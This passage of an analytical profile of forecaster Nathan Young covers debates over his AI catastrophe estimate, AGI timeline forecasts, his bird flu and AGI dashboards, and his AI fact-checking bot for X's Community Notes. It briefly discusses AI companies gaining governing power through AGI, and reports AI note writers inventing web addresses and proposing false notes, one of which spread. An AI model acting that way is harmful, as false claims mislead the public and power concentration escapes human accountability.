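One commenter replied that if AI systems control everything, people have lost power whether there are four systems or 40 billion. Another worried that people would permanently lose strikes and rebellion as ways to bargain with whoever governs them. SpaceX can't supply all the workers, capital and administration that a country needs, but AGI might.

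Young answered that an AI company might still depend on mineral suppliers, rented factories and contractors for the tiny share of work it couldn't do, and that it would struggle to control land without some government over it. This is plausible for a transition period, but the dependence shrinks as AI does more of the work. He had also pointed out in the post that no company has taken the East India Company's place. But that company ruled much of India with its own army, so a company with a large enough advantage has governed before. Every company since then has needed human workers, whom states could tax and arrest.

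More companies could also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each has an independent 1% chance of deploying a dangerous AGI, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three companies and 22% with 25. Young could reply that smaller companies are easier to govern and that rivals would watch each other, but these effects would have to cut each company's risk by a factor of about eight to bring the total for 25 companies back down to 3%.

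### Vibes as probabilities

One reader objected to Young publishing the number, arguing that a P(doom) is a prediction and that LessWrong is for "the opposite of vibes-based opinions". The reader would have upvoted the post without the figure, and withdrew a small downvote after seeing how clearly Young had labelled it. Young replied that people who downvote clear lists of considerations for falling short of very high standards will "tax disagreement". Another reader disagreed with most of Young's reasoning but upvoted the post anyway, suspecting that the downvotes were mainly for going against the community's opinion.

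Young was right to publish his reasoning, since readers could not have found the gaps in it otherwise. But he also told Bostock, "These are vibes, not predictions," and that defence doesn't work, because a claim that something has a 1% chance of happening is a prediction however casually someone makes it. He could have given a range, as he had on the podcast.

### What happened to two of his premises in 2026

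The idea that AGI was getting further away soon became harder to defend. Even in September 2025, one commenter thought it was true compared with early 2025 but not compared with 2023, the year Young was comparing with. Then Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, brought his forecasts forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He was forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030.

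Much of the reason was data from the research group METR, which measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought the length of these tasks was doubling every 5.5 months, and he now thought it was doubling every four. Both forecasters already expected AGI fairly soon, so their views don't establish what opinion is as a whole. But by Young's reasoning, shorter timelines leave less time to regulate and should push his estimate back up.

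StanislavKrym, another commenter on Young's post, had expected new algorithms to speed things up suddenly. When Young asked for a date, Krym didn't have one, but mentioned Kokotajlo's suggestion of perhaps an 8% chance of a breakthrough each year. At a constant 8%, the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 34%, but Krym thought the rate would change as companies hired more researchers.

The evidence on revenue is more mixed. Kokotajlo reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was in the $10 billion range and still growing about tenfold a year. Its coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February, nine months after its release. This growth doesn't show that revenue had stopped spreading among companies, because a fast-growing rival to OpenAI also divides the market. Only market share figures could show whether it had.

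Young also argued that divided revenue would hold back spending on data centres. In 2025, AnthonyC replied to the post that money probably wouldn't be the limit. Running models for customers brings in revenue, AnthonyC argued, so data centres would be worth building however little of the value the leading AI companies captured. AnthonyC added that if some of those companies failed, others could buy the computing power cheaply, much as they did with fibre-optic cable after the boom of the 1990s and early 2000s.

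### Made-up numbers and AI 2027

Young defended rough numbers again in the debate over AI 2027, which used a quantitative model to forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a long critique of the model. AI 2027 gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the length of task AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, and the curve reaches infinity within 50 months. titotal found little justification for this curve and drew six that arguably fit the existing data. They predicted superhuman coders at dates ranging from less than a year away to never.

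A comment on titotal's blog predicted that the slogan "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics" would do more harm than good. Young weakly disagreed and placed himself in the "make up statistics and be clear about that" camp. He thought forecasts made this way were useful on balance and that people should then investigate them. He also thought the AI 2027 team could probably admit to being wrong, perhaps more readily than journalists or academics.

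He had some evidence for that last point. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and awarded titotal $500 for finding them, though they stood by their main conclusion. But a correction only helps readers who hear about it. titotal knew of people who had based life decisions on AI 2027, and a video about it had millions of views.

A later EA Forum post, *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, objects that guesses are still guesses after someone puts them through a model. The objection applies to Young's 2023 model, whose 3% estimate is no more reliable than its inputs, though readers can see and change those inputs.

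Arepo, replying to Young on the EA Forum, liked forecasting but worried about making it normal to state a number without showing how you reached it or how confident you are. Young's 1% has this problem. He was clear that it was a vibe, but a reader who thinks it should be 10% can't tell which of his eleven considerations to argue with.

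## Forecast dashboards, an AI fact-checker and the present role, 2025 to 2026

Young's 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe was his own hunch. Two dashboards from the same year use other forecasters' numbers, and he used his judgement to choose the forecasts and decide how to combine them.

### The bird flu dashboard

In January 2025 Young and a developer named Rob (presumably Robert Gordon, his co-founder at FindingConsensus.AI) launched a website that tracked the risk from H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had spread to American cows. By then the virus had sickened 67 Americans and killed one, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Should we be panicked about bird flu?* (2025). The epidemiologist William Hanage told the Gazette that it wasn't yet time to panic but there was real cause for concern.

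The dashboard combined forecasts from Metaculus, prices from Kalshi (a US prediction market that uses real money) and advisories from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) into a single index. Toohey (2025), in *Prediction markets bet against bird flu becoming the next COVID-19*, reported that the dashboard put the chance of bird flu becoming as devastating as Covid at 5 in 100. Visitors could sign up to be emailed if the index changed significantly.

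Combining these inputs takes some judgement. Forecasting questions about an outbreak often concern an earlier step, such as a number of human cases, so someone has to estimate how often that step leads to disaster. In an invented example, if the chance of sustained spread between people is 20%, and the chance that such spread becomes as bad as Covid is 25%, the combined chance is 5%. A CDC advisory isn't a probability, so the makers have to decide how far a new one should move the index.

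Toohey called the risk "remarkably low", and the dashboard's tagline on Product Hunt's *Bird Flu Risk Dashboard* page was "'Little chance' of it being the next Covid". But Covid killed at least seven million people, so a 5% chance of a repeat amounts to at least 350,000 expected deaths. The dashboard's 5% also looks high beside Scott Alexander's forecast from around that time, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, of a 5% chance that H5N1 would start a sustained human pandemic within a year. Some pandemics are much milder than Covid, so a Covid-scale one should be less likely. Either the dashboard was more pessimistic than Alexander or it covered a longer period.

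According to its Product Hunt page, the site was meant to help people decide whether to take "costly actions" over H5N1. That partly answers Young's old complaint that forecasts ignore what a decision maker can change. For example, spending $100 on supplies that would save a household $4,000 in a pandemic is worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 2.5%, so an index of 5 would justify the purchase and an index of 1 wouldn't. This only works if the index is a true probability with a clear deadline, which a mixture of market prices and official advisories may not be.

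The CDC ended its emergency response to H5N1 in July 2025, and no Covid-scale outbreak followed that year. The dashboard had given that outcome a 95% chance. A forecaster who put the risk of such an outbreak at 1% would have given it 99%, and one year without an outbreak is too little evidence to show which forecast was better.

### The AGI timelines dashboard

Goodheart Labs publishes a dashboard that combines questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi about when AGI will arrive. In September 2025 the combined forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045.

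The sources don't all give the same kind of forecast. Young had once asked his readers how to combine two of them. One gave a single probability that, before 2030, an AI would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. The other gave a distribution of dates for "weakly general AI", from which readers could get a probability for any year.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. At the start of 2026, Market A gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and has no other question. Site B gives 50% by the end of 2030, 70% by 2035 and 90% by 2045. Averaging the two forecasts for 2030 gives 45%, but to average them for 2035, someone has to supply a number for Market A.

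One way is to assume that the chance is the same every year. A 40% chance over five years works out at about 9.7% a year, which can then be carried forward:

| By the end of | Market A | Site B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| 2035 | 64% (filled in) | 70% | 67% |
| 2045 | 87% (filled in) | 90% | 89% |

The average passes 50% in early 2032. Another method borrows the shape of Site B's curve. Market A's odds for 2030 are two thirds of Site B's, and applying the same ratio to later years gives 61% for 2035 and 86% for 2045. The two methods nearly agree here, but only because Site B's curve is close to a constant yearly chance. They would give different results if the curve showed AGI arriving either very soon or not for decades. Both methods have to extrapolate the 2045 figure because nobody on Market A has bet on that year, and the 90th percentile depends heavily on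 such extrapolations.

The choice of average matters too. When Young separately asked his readers how to combine three people's probabilities, he leaned towards averaging their logarithms. For 10%, 20% and 40%, this gives 20%. But for the chances that the event doesn't happen (90%, 80% and 60%), it gives about 76%, so the two results add up to only 96% rather than 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this, and gives 21% and 79%.

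The questions also define AGI differently, which is a more serious problem. An AI might fool a panel of judges years before it could do most office jobs. If forecasters expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2040, a combined date in the early 2030s is a good forecast of neither. The dashboard is probably more useful for showing whether expectations are changing, provided the set of questions stays the same. Young gave later AGI dates as one of his reasons for worrying less about AI, so it matters which questions' forecasts had moved.

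### How the Community Notes bot worked

Young's other project of 2025 dealt with claims people had already made. Community Notes is X's fact-checking system, in which contributors propose notes on posts and other contributors' ratings decide which ones X shows. The system looks for agreement between people who normally disagree, so a simple majority isn't enough. For example, a note liked by six of ten left-leaning raters and six of ten right-leaning raters has a better chance of appearing than one liked by all ten on the left and three on the right, even though the latter has more support.

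X began letting AI propose notes in 2025, with people still doing all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's own team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September.

Contributors could request a note on a post, and if enough of them did, X might send the post to Young's bot. X sent the bot only a very small fraction of eligible posts, because the feature was a test and, as Young admitted, "our note writer is mediocre".

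The bot then passed the post to Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a language model that searches the web and summarizes what it finds, with citations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the post and the research and decided whether a note was needed. If so, it picked one to three sources and wrote a note of fewer than 280 characters.

Young instructed Claude to add facts and avoid passing judgement on the post. One of his examples concerned rumours that President Trump had died. The bad note called the rumours false, while the good note said that Trump had been seen golfing on 29 August 2025, according to Reuters, and linked to the report. Young explained in the prompt that the death "might be real for all we know", but the bot could support the sighting. Notes like this should also appeal to raters on both sides, since they contain less to dispute.

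Language models often invent web addresses, so the bot then opened the link, copied the page's text and asked Claude whether it supported the note. Alex Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes his own bot, which deals with invented links earlier. It cites only addresses that a real search has returned, and rejects any note in which Claude has written an address itself. Young's check had the advantage of testing what the page said as well as whether it existed, but it would reject a correct note if the website blocked bots.

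Finally, Claude rejected notes on sarcastic or rhetorical posts, notes claiming that something had not happened, and notes that mostly agreed with the post. Young added these filters because the bot had been producing "far too many mediocre/bad notes". The remaining notes went to X for people to rate.

The second filter dealt with a fault that Young found very hard to fix. The bot "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing only a small sample of the evidence. A search may find no report of an event because it missed the report or because the event happened only an hour ago. The source check was little help, because a cited page can be accurate and still omit later events. There was also no independent check inside the bot, since the same model drafted the note, compared it with the source and ran the filters. If Claude misread a joke as a factual claim while writing, it could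 easily do so again while filtering.

Young also wanted the bot to search with keywords instead of the post's wording, which he thought was often biased or confusing, and to test for sarcasm first. He wanted it to use feedback from users, and he wanted to build tools for comparing note writers.

### The first AI note and its audience

The bot wrote the first AI note that human raters approved for display. Young announced this in his Substack post, citing a lead engineer at X who credited the bot with the achievement. The post is undated but probably dates from late September 2025 or soon after. By then, raters had approved several more of the bot's notes, and people had seen them over 700,000 times in three weeks.

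That is a large audience for a new project, but it came from very few notes. All the AI writers on X together proposed only 93 notes in September 2025, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Views depend mostly on how popular the post is, so one note under a viral post could account for much of the total. Young didn't say how many notes the bot had proposed or what share raters had approved, which would be better measures of its quality.

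Young thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Foundation for funding the work. Much of the foundation's money came from Vitalik Buterin, who had earlier paid for Viewpoints.xyz. Young doubted that the work would have happened without these funders, but did not say how much they gave.

His main argument for AI writers was speed. A note does more good if it appears while people are still sharing the post, and Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached. But a bot that waits for many people to request a note starts late. AI writers receive posts and submit notes through an API. In June 2026, the typical post in the API's smallest feed, where posts have the most requests, was already ten hours old when it arrived. In the largest feed, which requires much less evidence of demand, the typical post was about three hours old.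 X opens that feed only to AI writers with a good record, so a new bot like Young's would have had trouble submitting notes early, however quickly it wrote them.

### AI note writers since then

The share of visible notes that AI writes has grown very quickly:

| Period | AI share of the notes X shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5 to 10% | Columbia Journalism Review |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
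| Early January 2026 | about 18% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | at least 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | at least 52% | Miller and colleagues |

The first figure comes from Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) and covers eight AI accounts. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported the winter figures in *Grok, is this true?* and the May figure, which covers only eight AI contributors, in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The June figure counts only the Community Writer, X's own AI system.

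Raters seem to like these notes. The R Street Institute looked at seven months of data up to March 2026 and found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of posts. X sends AI writers posts that people have already flagged in some way, while a human can write a note on any post, including those that hardly anyone will see. X also limits how much a weak bot can write. Under the rules of June 2026, X scores each bot by subtracting its unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing by its total notes, excluding undecided notes with few ratings. A bot with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful and 80 undecided that count toward the total scores 10% and may submit 50 notes a day, while one that scores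 20% may submit 500. Good bots therefore supply most of the AI notes, and nothing similar happens with people.

A field test of a single bot had a less favourable result. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that X showed 13% of their bot's notes and 18% of the human notes in their sample. They attributed the gap partly to the fact that the bot had to submit later, so it received fewer ratings. The bot still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers.

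When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, about half the time they said it was unnecessary. The R Street Institute describes bots that fact-checked memes and entertainment clips, and it mentions Young's bot as an early case. It also credits his stronger filters with improving the bot's performance, but Young reported only that he had added them and gave no before-and-after figures.

Journalists have found worse errors. In October 2025 an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly claiming that new video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The Columbia Journalism Review did not name the AI writer's operator. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Young's case for AI notes depends on people deciding which of them the public sees, but a draft is visible to thousands of contributors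 and can spread before that decision is made.

The rating system can also block accurate notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta describes a rumour about rigged ballot counting in Los Angeles. Fact-checkers quickly wrote it up, and people and bots proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. She also found that state and local government websites often block bots, so her own bot had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published. She still approves each note before it goes to the raters.

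In its report on May's figures, Indicator worried that power over fact-checking was passing to the people who ran the bots, "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". That description fit Young and Rob in 2025. By October, DiResta had found that X ran the six AI writers that dominated the system. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts. They answer concerns about control by saying that it gets no special access, that its code is public and that human raters have the final say over every note.

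Those safeguards make it harder for X to push through a biased note. They do less to stop X's system from passing over certain posts, because raters can't approve a note that nobody has written. Human contributors can write some of the missing notes, and in June 2026, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no AI-proposed note. Independent bots could write more. That may now be the best argument for projects like Young's, since X no longer needs outsiders to supply large numbers of notes.

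### Young's current work

At the end of his post on the bot, Young wrote that he would probably try to raise money for an organisation to develop AI note writing and encourage other social media companies to adopt the open-source Community Notes algorithm. It is unclear whether he founded it. Some of what he wanted has happened anyway. Miller and colleagues report that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and X has released the Community Writer's code for anyone to use.

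The evidence for his other roles is older. Young's Manifund profile lists him as a forecaster at the Swift Centre, but it is undated and his last recorded activity on the site was a donation in 2025, so it doesn't establish that he still held that role in December 2026. The AGI dashboard links his forecasting work to Goodheart Labs in September 2025 but doesn't give his job title.

His Substack, "Predictive Text", covers "Forecasting, short stories, goodness", according to a Reletter directory listing from about late 2024. The listing counts 70 issues, all free, and names two authors, Nathan Young and Terry Young, a professor emeritus who works on healthcare systems. Nathan Young was still using the newsletter in autumn 2025, when he announced the AI note there and asked readers who wanted to support his work to get in touch or buy a subscription.
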